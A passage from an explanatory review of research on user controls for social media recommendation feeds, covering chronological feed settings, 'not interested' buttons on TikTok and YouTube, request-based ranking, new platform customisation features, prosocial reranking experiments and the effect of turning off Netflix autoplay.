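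The closest available figure is from X, where 24 percent of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the chronological feed when they joined. That is far more than the few percent of people who use ranking controls on most platforms. On X, though, the two feeds were tabs on the main screen. Bits of Freedom's summons also cited X in 2025 as a platform whose settings persist, although it is less certain that they persisted in the same way in July 2023. The participants were active users who had joined a survey panel, and they reported which feed they used themselves. The figure can't be applied to Instagram, where many people come for photos and short videos more than for news.

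Low use of a feed that keeps resetting is weak evidence that people don't want it. Suppose 30 of every 100 users prefer the chronological feed and select it. The app forgets this whenever they close it, and each time they reopen it, one in ten of those still switching back gives up for good. After 20 reopenings, fewer than four of the 30 are left:

30 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 3.6

A company that counted users at that point would find about 4 percent using the chronological feed, even though 30 percent still preferred it. It would find the same figure if only 4 percent had ever wanted the feed, so the usage figure alone can't distinguish the two cases. If the app had remembered users' choices, the 30 percent would have needed to select the feed only once. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the real rate would depend on how many steps the switch takes and how much people care.

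A persistent setting doesn't remove the default's influence either. Most people may never look for another feed, and some who try one may keep it out of habit. Meta's default strongly affected how many people hid like counts. Its ranked feed is still the default in the Netherlands, so the number of people who leave it will probably understate how many would be content without it. It would help to know how many people who try the chronological feed still use it a month later, and how many have deliberately gone back.

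Meta's slow launch may have created a way to measure the effect of the new interface. For about two months, roughly 4 percent of Dutch users still had the old interface, while everyone else had a feed choice that was easier to find and that lasted. Only Meta has the records to show why those users were still waiting. If Meta picked them at random, the difference in how much the two groups used the chronological feed would show the combined effect of making the choice easier to find and making it last. If they were waiting because of bugs on particular phones, the groups could differ in other ways too.

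## Do "not interested" buttons change what people are shown?

On TikTok, accounts that marked every cooking video "Not interested" got 84 percent fewer cooking videos than accounts that kept watching them. Skipping the videos cut the number by about half. Both methods sometimes failed once an account started watching the topic again.

### What a press can change

When someone presses "not interested", the simplest response is to remove that item for good, but apps don't always do this. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of records from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. Among 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report", about 8 percent were later shown a video they had already flagged.

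Pressing the button can also lower the score of a creator or a topic. In code that Twitter has since replaced, one press lowered the scores of an author's tweets for that user for 140 days, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A fixed penalty like this can last its full term regardless of what the person watches in the meantime.

In many systems, pressing "not interested" also provides training data for the model that predicts what the person will do next. On X, for example, a press affects the scores of other posts only if it changes the model's predictions. That effect may be delayed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X can reuse posts it has already scored when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes.

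Such training examples are rare. Only about 29 percent of the Kuaishou users flagged anything during the month, and 60 percent of those who did flagged fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw. The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos, so flagging at that rate would produce fewer than five negative examples. Kuaishou couldn't easily have inferred the flags from viewing time, because users watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they flagged it.

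The effect of pressing "Not interested" fades if the system gives more weight to recent behaviour. Suppose an app keeps a score for a viewer's interest in fitness and moves it a tenth of the way towards the value of each new reaction. A full watch counts as 1, a skip as 0 and a press of the button as −1. The table shows the scores of two viewers who start at 0.8 and later go back to watching fitness videos.

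| Stage | Viewer who skips | Viewer who presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After 10 skips or presses | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| After 5 full watches | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| After 10 full watches | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| After 20 full watches | 0.91 | 0.83 |

After 20 full watches, both viewers' scores are higher than at the start, even though the second viewer never withdrew the "not interested" presses. The presses slowed the recovery, as that viewer needed ten watches to get back above 0.5, compared with four for the first viewer. The delay would probably be longer in a real app, because an app that gives fitness a low score offers few fitness videos.

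### Testing the button on identical accounts

A fair comparison of pressing "not interested" and skipping needs accounts with the same viewing history. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University found a way to copy that history from one account to another. They ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones and intercepted the messages it sends to TikTok about what an account has watched. They then altered the messages to seem to come from a new account and sent them again. TikTok responded as if the new account had watched the same videos.

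To check this, the researchers trained one account on cooking videos and cloned its history four times. They fetched the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any further viewing, because reporting it would have changed the feed. The clones' feeds contained far more cooking than those of three new accounts, and the amount didn't differ detectably from the original's.

The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. Kaplan and colleagues ran it five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its For You feed. The account watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A language model labelled each video's topic from its description, hashtags and other text, and its labels matched those of human raters about 95 percent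 of the time.

In this phase, sports betting took up 44.5 percent of the feed, the same share as cooking, and fitness took up 38 percent. Betting and fitness each made up only 1.5 percent of the feed of a baseline account that skipped everything. The search may have sped up the change, since the baseline account didn't search for anything.

In the second phase, the researchers made four copies of each trained account. Two copies skipped every video, and the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". A preliminary test with cooking also included accounts that kept watching. Out of 400 videos in each group, those accounts got 122 cooking videos, the accounts that skipped got 64, and the accounts that pressed the button got 19. The count for the accounts that pressed the button was not significantly different from that of an account with no history.

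The main runs were less consistent. The button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting. In the other five runs, skipping seemed to work about as well. The accounts that used the button watched each video first, which signalled interest that the press then had to counteract. Someone who presses the button straight away might get better results.

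### What happened when the accounts watched again

In the third phase, one account in each identical pair kept skipping videos on the topic or pressing "not interested", while the other started watching them again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that had started watching again got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing the button |
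|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button seems to offer better protection than skipping, though 15 runs are not many. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 15. Sports betting returned least often, perhaps partly because TikTok regulates gambling content more closely. Its rarity in the baseline feed doesn't explain the difference, because fitness was just as rare there.

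A relapse by this definition could also be fairly small. If the account that kept pressing the button got four videos on the topic out of 200, its twin needed only 15, or 7.5 percent of its feed, to count as having relapsed. That is far below the level at the end of the first phase. The paper says the topic came to dominate many of these feeds again, but the count of relapses can't show how many feeds it dominated.

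Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. It concludes that users may need to press it continually. But when the accounts stopped pressing it in the third phase, they also began watching videos on the topic, which is what had originally filled their feeds with it.

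The experiment therefore can't show whether a topic comes back on its own. A better test would have taken accounts that had pressed the button for 200 videos and had them treat every later video alike. If cooking had then returned to those feeds, TikTok would have been discarding the earlier presses without any new sign of interest.

The length of the second phase also matters. Kaplan and colleagues stopped at 200 videos partly because more negative feedback might have left nothing on the topic to watch in the third phase. A person who kept pressing the button for longer might have few such videos left to go back to. Real people would probably also find other things to watch, which the accounts never did. On YouTube, after bots switched from far-right to centrist videos, far-right videos soon became rare in the sidebar.

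### A forgotten decision or a change of mind?

TikTok's behaviour is easy to defend in some cases. Someone who rejected cooking videos during a diet and now watches them to the end probably wants some of them back. If old "not interested" presses always outweighed new viewing, this person would have to remember the presses and find a way to undo them. TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to use and enjoy the app, and by that standard it is fair to bring cooking videos back when someone starts watching them again.

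The same response is harmful to someone who is trying to give up betting. They pressed the button because they expected to be tempted, so watching a betting video late at night doesn't mean they have changed their mind. Pressing the button also takes deliberate effort, especially on TikTok, where users first have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu, so it is odd to let a few minutes of watching cancel dozens of presses.

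It therefore matters how many videos someone has to watch before a topic fills their feed again, and the experiment doesn't settle this. The accounts watched every video on the topic that they were offered, which is stronger evidence of renewed interest than one lapse. A feed that filled up again after a single betting video would be much harder to justify than one that filled up after 100.

One button covers both "I've seen enough of this today" and "Keep this away from me", which is part of the problem. An app could offer these as separate options, or ask before bringing back a topic that someone has rejected many times. TikTok also has keyword filters, which Kaplan and colleagues didn't test. What someone watches shouldn't weaken a filter, but a filter can miss videos that avoid the chosen word. Some newer feeds let people describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid.

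Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the paper's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as promised is a dark pattern under the Digital Services Act. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment when the article appeared. But "Not interested" isn't clearly a promise about future recommendations, whereas choosing a feed, as in the Dutch case against Meta, is plainly a decision about what the app should show next.

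### Why two audits of YouTube disagree

Two audits of YouTube, both from around 2022, reached opposite conclusions about which control works best. The larger one, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing.

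The researchers then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants reviewed about 40,000 of these pairs, and a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The control group pressed the same button without sending any feedback, so the difference between the groups measures the feedback's effect.

The smaller audit, in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), used 140 bots in August 2022, one of which failed. Each bot watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeated a single strategy 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers also surveyed US adults, and the last column of the table shows how people who had used each control rated its effectiveness, from 1 to 5.

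| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic on the homepage | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.4 |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's audit and the most effective in the other. One reason is that the bots used it more intensively, rejecting videos on the same topic again and again within a few hours and watching nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and otherwise used YouTube normally, which could include watching similar videos. The bots' result is therefore closer to the button's maximum effect, and Mozilla's is closer to what people usually get from it.

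The bots' figures also cover only the homepage. None of the controls significantly affected the recommendations beside a playing video, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the playing video influences that list more than the person's earlier actions do. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, covers both the homepage and the sidebar, and also reports weaker effects in the sidebar. Someone who rejects a topic on the homepage and then opens a video about it can therefore expect to see more of it.

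The audits also defined success differently. In the bot audit, success meant fewer recommendations on the whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated recommendations from the channels the bots had rejected, but other channels on the same topic remained or took their place. "Not interested" reduced recommendations from both groups. Mozilla looked for recommendations that resembled the rejected video, and the closest match is often the next video from the same channel. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the channel control also did best in Mozilla's data when the rejected and recommended videos came from different channels.

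Deleting videos from the watch history probably worked better in the bots' audit than it did for volunteers because the bots cleared nearly all of their history. Each bot had watched 40 videos and made 40 attempts at deletion. A volunteer who removed one video usually had a long history left.

Liu and colleagues' percentages are based on small counts. With "Not interested", the number of homepage recommendations on the topic fell from 57 of 200 to 7. That drop is large, but testing more bots could easily change how the less effective controls rank.

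According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube rejected Mozilla's criticism, saying that the method didn't account for how its controls work. The objection has some merit, because a similar video from another channel isn't a malfunction if a control is meant to remove only one video or channel. But Mozilla also found failures at this narrower task. After people asked YouTube not to recommend a channel, about 0.1 percent of later recommendations still came from it, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group. Some of those people may have watched the channel again after finding it through search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

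Many of Mozilla's participants complained that rejected topics always came back. The controls were about equally effective within a week of the rejection, within four weeks and later, so the data don't show them wearing off. A weak control can give the same impression. In the control group, about 23 of every 1,000 recommendations were bad. If the percentages in the table applied to all recommendations, the best control would reduce that to about 13 and "Not interested" to about 20, so frequent YouTube users would still keep seeing bad recommendations.

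### Who knows about these buttons and uses them

In Liu and colleagues' survey, 94 percent of US adults who use YouTube knew about "Dislike", but only 56 percent knew about "Not interested" and 35 percent about "Don't recommend channel". The researchers recruited 300 people online, dropped those who failed attention checks and weighted the rest to match YouTube's adult users by age and gender. They left out anyone who answered "not sure", so the real figures could be somewhat lower.

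Among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about the "Not interested" button, 83 percent had used it to remove some. Regular use can still be rare, because people can try the button once and never use it again. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a user study of how people give feedback to recommender systems, 21 participants had marked posts "Not interested", while only two had blocked a user. The study also lists nine ways people deliberately change their ordinary behaviour to steer a feed.

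People's confidence in the controls varies. In Mozilla's survey of 2,758 people, 39.3 percent thought YouTube's controls made no difference to their recommendations, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. These respondents may be unusually dissatisfied, because they volunteered for a project on regrettable recommendations. The users in Liu and colleagues' survey were more positive, and the two controls they rated highest also did best in Mozilla's experiment.

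Making a button easier to find seems to increase its use. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button in Mozilla's extension took one. Volunteers who saw this button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for a group that had only YouTube's controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can distort a comparison, but the ratio between the groups barely changed. People who saw the button didn't watch fewer videos.

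Platforms can also learn from dislikes that people never report. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes a model Kuaishou tested that treated brief views as negative feedback. Engagement rose by up to 0.16 percent, and people used the "reduce similar videos" function 0.25 percent less. These gains are small, and brief viewing is an uncertain sign of dislike, since Kuaishou users had watched some videos to the end before flagging them.

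De Toni and colleagues propose using flags to set a limit on unwanted videos instead of treating each flag as one more training example. Their method removes items that score below a threshold and fills the gaps with videos that the person has watched before and not flagged. It sets the threshold using records from n users, so that

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average share of flagged items in those users' recommendations, and α is the highest share allowed. With records from 999 users and a limit of 1 percent, R must be at most about 0.9 percent. If future users behave like those in the records, the expected share of flagged items then stays within the limit.

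The guarantee applies to the average, so some people could still see much more than 1 percent. It also covers only what people flag. Among Kuaishou users who flagged anything, more than 95 percent already flagged less than 1 percent of what they saw, so a 1 percent limit would make little difference to most of them, even if they skipped many more unwanted videos without flagging them.

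## Can a feed follow stated aims, and what does that do to use?

A "Not interested" button only lets people react to what a feed has already shown them. Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, Instagram, Threads, Facebook and YouTube began letting at least some users say in advance what they want to see.

A feed can also follow an aim that someone other than the user considers good. A platform or a team of researchers might decide that people should see less hostility between political parties, and rerank the posts they see accordingly. Such a feed may well be better for people, but it doesn't fully preserve their choice, because they didn't set its aim and may not know what it is.

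Studies of feeds that follow users' stated aims have been small, and most asked whether people felt in control. The main test of feeds that follow aims chosen by others tracked thousands of people for six months and recorded how long they spent on each platform.

### How a written request changes the ranking

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how a recommender system can take account of a written request while still using its predictions of engagement. They add one term to the usual weighted sum:

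score = predicted engagement + w × fit with the request

Fit means how satisfied the person would be with the item, given what they asked for. The request can apply to one evening, such as asking for films with bad weather, or it can be a standing rule, such as never recommending war films.

A large language model can judge how well an item fits a request by reading the request and a description of the item, but it would have to do this for every item in the pool, which may hold billions. Carroll and colleagues therefore used language models only to produce training examples, 220,000 in all. One model wrote requests that users of the film-rating site MovieLens might plausibly make, and another scored how well randomly chosen films matched them.

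The researchers then trained a faster pair of models to imitate those scores. Like X's retrieval model, they convert the request and each film into lists of numbers, and how well the two lists match approximates the language model's score. The system can prepare the films' lists in advance, so each new request needs only one conversion, whereas scoring a million films directly with the language model would take a million judgements.

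This makes it practical for a request to affect which items reach the shortlist, as well as their order. That matters most to people whose aims differ from their history. If someone has watched fitness videos for years and now wants gardening videos, a shortlist based on their history may contain none, and reordering it won't add any.

Adding the two scores directly worked less well, probably because their values were spread out so differently. The researchers instead ranked all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit, and combined the ranks. If the two weights add up to one, as in an ordinary weighted average, then

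combined rank = w × rank for the request + (1 − w) × rank for engagement

In the user study, w was 0.995, so one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement can still decide between films that fit the request about equally well, because MovieLens has about 87,000 films and two such films can be thousands of places apart in the engagement ranking. The table shows this with three invented films. The film with the lowest combined rank comes first.

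| Film | Rank for the request | Rank for engagement | Combined rank, w = 0.995 | Combined rank, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30,000 | 170 | 27,002 |
| B | 100 | 2,000 | 110 | 1,810 |
| C | 5,000 | 10 | 4,975 | 509 |

With the higher weight, film B ranks first because it suits both the request and the person's history, while with the lower weight film C ranks first, although thousands of films fit the request better. A user couldn't tell from the text box which weight the platform had chosen.

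Platforms usually choose such weights by experiment. If they judge the experiments by time spent, requests that lead people to watch less may end up with little weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

The method scores one item at a time, so it can't handle a request for a feed that is half comedy and half news. It also has to fill the list when few items fit, so a request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*. A request for a single subject could narrow a feed as much as engagement ranking does, although the person would have asked for it.

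### What 19 film fans made of it

Carroll and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users. A language model wrote requests meant to turn one person's recommendations into another's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two sets of recommendations, and the written requests closed 30 to 45 percent of what remained.

They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for good recommendations with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. The order varied from person to person.

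| Measure | Filters and requests | Filters only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Films the person had already watched | 5% | 15% | Yes |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |

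The difference in how easily people could express their preferences is large enough to be convincing even with 19 participants. One participant said they knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't assign it to a genre. Another began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer on purpose so the results could surprise her.

The claim that requests don't reduce engagement is much weaker. With 19 people trying both versions, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, far larger than most ranking changes produce. Pressing "Interested" also isn't the same as watching a film, and eight minutes is too short to show whether anyone would come back.

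The share of "Interested" films may be slightly higher only because people had already seen fewer of the films. If nobody marked a film as both watched and interesting, people were interested in about 17 percent of the unseen films in both versions. In that case, requests would have helped by removing familiar films, without making the unfamiliar ones more appealing on average.

The participants were also film enthusiasts, and the researchers found some of them through university channels and personal connections. The engagement-based recommendations came from a standard algorithm in a Microsoft toolkit. Recommendations from a streaming service with years of viewing data might be harder to improve on.

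### Putting an aim into words

Many people don't have a clear request ready. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from an interview about what each person wanted. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent of the time. A separate group, who set up their feeds by hand in a structured way, preferred their own feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent, which is not a significant difference. The interview seems to have helped, though comparing each method with the baseline is weaker evidence than comparing the two methods directly.

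Some participants in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds built from written intentions, found their interests hard to describe. One struggled to define a kind of post they didn't want to see. Several thought it would help to give examples of posts they liked or disliked. Others already felt perfectly in control of their engagement-ranked feeds, so describing their interests in writing wouldn't solve a problem for them.

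People also need a way to find and change old requests. Someone who asked for marathon training in spring may be tired of it by autumn and have forgotten why it keeps appearing. *PILOT* (2025) tested several types of control in a working system on Bluesky, a social network where outside developers can build feeds. Quick reactions helped people adjust their feeds while browsing, and written rules suited more deliberate choices. Tools for inspecting recorded preferences helped people understand and correct what had built up over time. More powerful controls didn't always take more effort, as long as people could see what the system had recorded and check its effects.

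In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) focused on the data behind the recommendations. They built a clickable, TikTok-like mock-up and interviewed 19 people as they tried it. Sliders let people set how much weight the feed gave to demographic details, searches, interactions, declared interests and friends' activity. A coloured icon on each video showed which type of data had contributed most to the recommendation, and a "data diary" linked past actions to changes in the feed. Another setting let people choose whether recommendations relied on recent or long-term behaviour. Someone who had lapsed into watching betting videos the night before could tell the app to rely on their behaviour over the previous year instead.

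Participants said these features helped them understand personalisation and trust the system more. But the sliders were in a mock-up and didn't change anyone's real recommendations, so the interviews show only that people liked the idea. With a real feed, they might find that five sliders interact in confusing ways, or set them once and never adjust them again.

### What the large platforms now offer

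Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page summarises the interests Instagram has inferred and uses for a person's recommendations, and lets them ask for more or less of any topic. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature for Reels in December 2025, and updates to that post announced its extension to the Explore tab in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change made in one place applies to all three. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running".

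According to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who added snowboarding as a topic was surprised at how quickly the recommendations adjusted, although the app labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. The reporter couldn't ask for fewer advertisements. A request for more posts from followed accounts returned an error, according to Techmgzn's *Instagram Now Lets You Tune Its Algorithm, But There's One Big Catch*. People can therefore use this tool to change which topics Instagram recommends, but not to get fewer recommendations and more posts from the accounts they follow.

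Threads, which Meta also owns, lets users adjust their feed for three days by writing a request in ordinary language in a public post that begins "Dear Algo", according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Three days suits Meta's examples, which include a live basketball game and a television series that someone hasn't finished, but a user with a lasting aim would have to post about 120 times a year. Having to ask publicly could also deter someone with an eating disorder from requesting less about dieting. For longer-term use, Threads has custom feeds for particular topics or people, which Meta's *User Control* lists. In October, Facebook added written prompts for its main feed and Reels, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

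YouTube gives the stated aim its own feed, next to the usual Home feed. YouTube's help page gives the example of asking for guided meditations under 10 minutes to unwind after work. Each person can have one of these feeds, which expires after 30 days without use. The feature was available only in the United States and in English when it launched in May 2026. Carson (2026), in *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*, was still recommending it in late November.

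Videos watched in YouTube's custom feed go into the person's viewing history and may influence the Home feed, so a stated aim can start a feedback loop of its own. Someone who asks for meditation videos for one stressful week might keep getting them on Home afterwards. The custom feed works only if people leave their watch and search histories on, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That requirement makes sense for a request such as "something different from my usual feed", but it excludes people who turned their history off to stop YouTube from profiling them.

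X's custom timelines let people choose from ready-made topics. They covered more than 75 subjects at launch in April 2026 and were initially limited to paying subscribers on Apple devices, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). X said the timelines worked even better for topics a person already engaged with, so they may be least useful to people who want to develop a new interest. X also introduced a way to snooze topics such as politics or sport in the "For You" feed. Social Media Today compared the timelines to topic feeds that Twitter tried in 2019.

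These controls may well increase use. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has said that giving people a meaningful amount of control is in the company's business interest, and according to the headline of Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed*, the reporter can't stop scrolling. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more use wouldn't by itself show that people were better off. If someone's aim is to unwind for ten minutes before bed, a successful feed might even reduce viewing. YouTube says on its help page that it is monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue, but gives no results.

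No outside researchers appear to have published a controlled test of any of these tools. They could run one using the account-cloning method from *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They would give identical accounts the same history, enter a request on half of them, and then have all of them watch content that conflicts with the request, to see how much behaviour it takes to override it. They would also need to test whether people find the controls. Instagram has been testing ways to open them directly from the feed, including a pull-down gesture and buttons under each Reel, according to The Next Web (2026).

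### When someone else chooses the aim

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' involvement. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and three through a competition. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in their feeds to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared on the screen. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, covering the US presidential election.

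| Ranking | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
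| Add News | Added news on topics that matched the person's feed, from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings |

The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. Across all five alternatives, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. One alternative, Diverse Approval, instead reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

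Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar change of 2.1 points in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility down people's X feeds for ten days.

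People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. An index of good and bad experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both rankings added posts from accounts people didn't follow, perhaps displacing posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that news about the other side may be depressing, and admits that it didn't really test the rankings on users beforehand.

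These falls are small, but they show why it matters who chooses the aim. Participants had agreed to join an experiment, but they hadn't asked for more news or for posts that challenged stereotypes. Someone who had asked for these might accept a less pleasant feed to get them, while someone who uses Facebook to keep up with family might not. Averages across all participants don't show this difference.

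### Do such feeds cost platforms little?

Stray and colleagues conclude that the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive, so economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier algorithms. The X result supports this, because if X's ranking had already maximised time spent, a change made by outsiders couldn't have increased it. People usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and the experiment ran longer than that, so novelty probably doesn't explain the results.

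But a fall of 22 seconds a day may not be small for Facebook. The results of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment with hiding toxic posts imply that people spent an average of about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in a desktop browser. If that average also applied here, the fall would be between 2 and 3 percent. Kuaishou's researchers thought a far smaller change in engagement was worth reporting.

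Time spent may also be a poor measure of the cost. In that earlier experiment, the number of ads people saw on Facebook fell about three times as much, in percentage terms, as the time they spent there. The main outcomes of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cover attitudes, well-being, experiences and use, but not advertising. The researchers had planned to report engagement per post seen, but a software fault made the count of Facebook posts unreliable, so they reported total engagement instead.

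The extension worked only in desktop browsers, while most social media use happens on phones. If people moved some of their Facebook time to the phone app, where their usual ranking remained in place, the experiment overstated the platform's loss. If new rankings on phones would also have put people off, the experiment understated the loss. The researchers argue that the effect on polarisation would be larger if a platform applied the rankings everywhere, partly because they couldn't change phone feeds. By the same reasoning, the platform's loss could be larger too.

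The participants were also an unusual group. Market research firms recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop computer. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, the analysis included only the 55 percent who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates did not differ between groups, so the comparison between rankings is fair. But it covers only people willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months, and others might be quicker to leave a feed they disliked.

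Changing the ranking on a whole platform would have effects that no browser extension can reproduce. Creators would learn what the new ranking rewarded and change what they posted, which could make the feed more appealing or duller. Running language models on every new post would also cost money, although a cheaper model trained to imitate them, as in CTRL-Rec, could reduce the cost.

Several members of the team are now working on GreenEarth, a project that would let Bluesky users choose their feed's aim themselves, by selecting feeds like these or creating their own. The project could also show how many people want such a feed and how long they keep it, which an experiment that assigns feeds at random can't show.

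## Do breaks, limits and reminders to stop reduce use?

When a Chinese video platform showed people reminders to go to sleep, they used the app more late at night. But in two US experiments, turning off autoplay and letting people set their own time limits each reduced use by a little over 20 minutes a day.

These designs act at different moments. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll keeps loading posts, so turning them off restores a natural stopping point. A self-set limit lets someone decide in the morning how long to spend on an app that evening. A reminder to stop appears during use, when the next video is already queued.

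| Design | People analysed | Effect on use | Duration | Participants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off on Netflix | 76 | 21 fewer minutes a day | Measured for 10–17 days | 16 of the 92 invited |
| Self-set limits on social media, YouTube and browsers | 1,933 | 22 fewer minutes a day | Fairly steady for 12 weeks | 5.6% |
| Celebrity sleep reminders in a video feed | 200,000 | 14.75% more late-night use, 2.18% more use overall | Late-night use still 3.6% higher eight weeks later | None, because the data came from the platform's logs |

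### When the next episode doesn't start by itself

Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), Schaffner and colleagues recruited US adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and randomly assigned half of them to turn autoplay off. A browser extension checked the setting, which applied to all of a person's devices. Participants also asked Netflix for their viewing records, which gave the researchers a six-month baseline.

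Before the experiment, people watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions that averaged 56 minutes. Compared with the control group, those without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day, had sessions 17.6 minutes shorter, and paused 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't clearly change, so people don't seem to have made up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner.

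Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased less, so the 21 minutes reflects a smaller increase, not a fall from their usual viewing. Session length is cleaner evidence, because it fell in the group without autoplay and stayed about the same in the control group. The researchers compared both results with each group's averages over 164 earlier periods of the same length. Those periods overlap heavily, so they provide less information about ordinary variation than 164 separate periods would.

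Nobody may have been watching during some of the saved minutes. Netflix's records don't show whether anyone is watching, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep. Autoplay can keep episodes playing after the viewer falls asleep, while without it the recorded viewing ends with the current episode.

The researchers also removed some people who hadn't turned autoplay off when asked, so the result describes those who followed the instruction. The average effect across everyone asked to turn it off would probably be smaller. The study lasted about two weeks, so it can't show whether people eventually press "Next Episode" as automatically as they once let episodes play.

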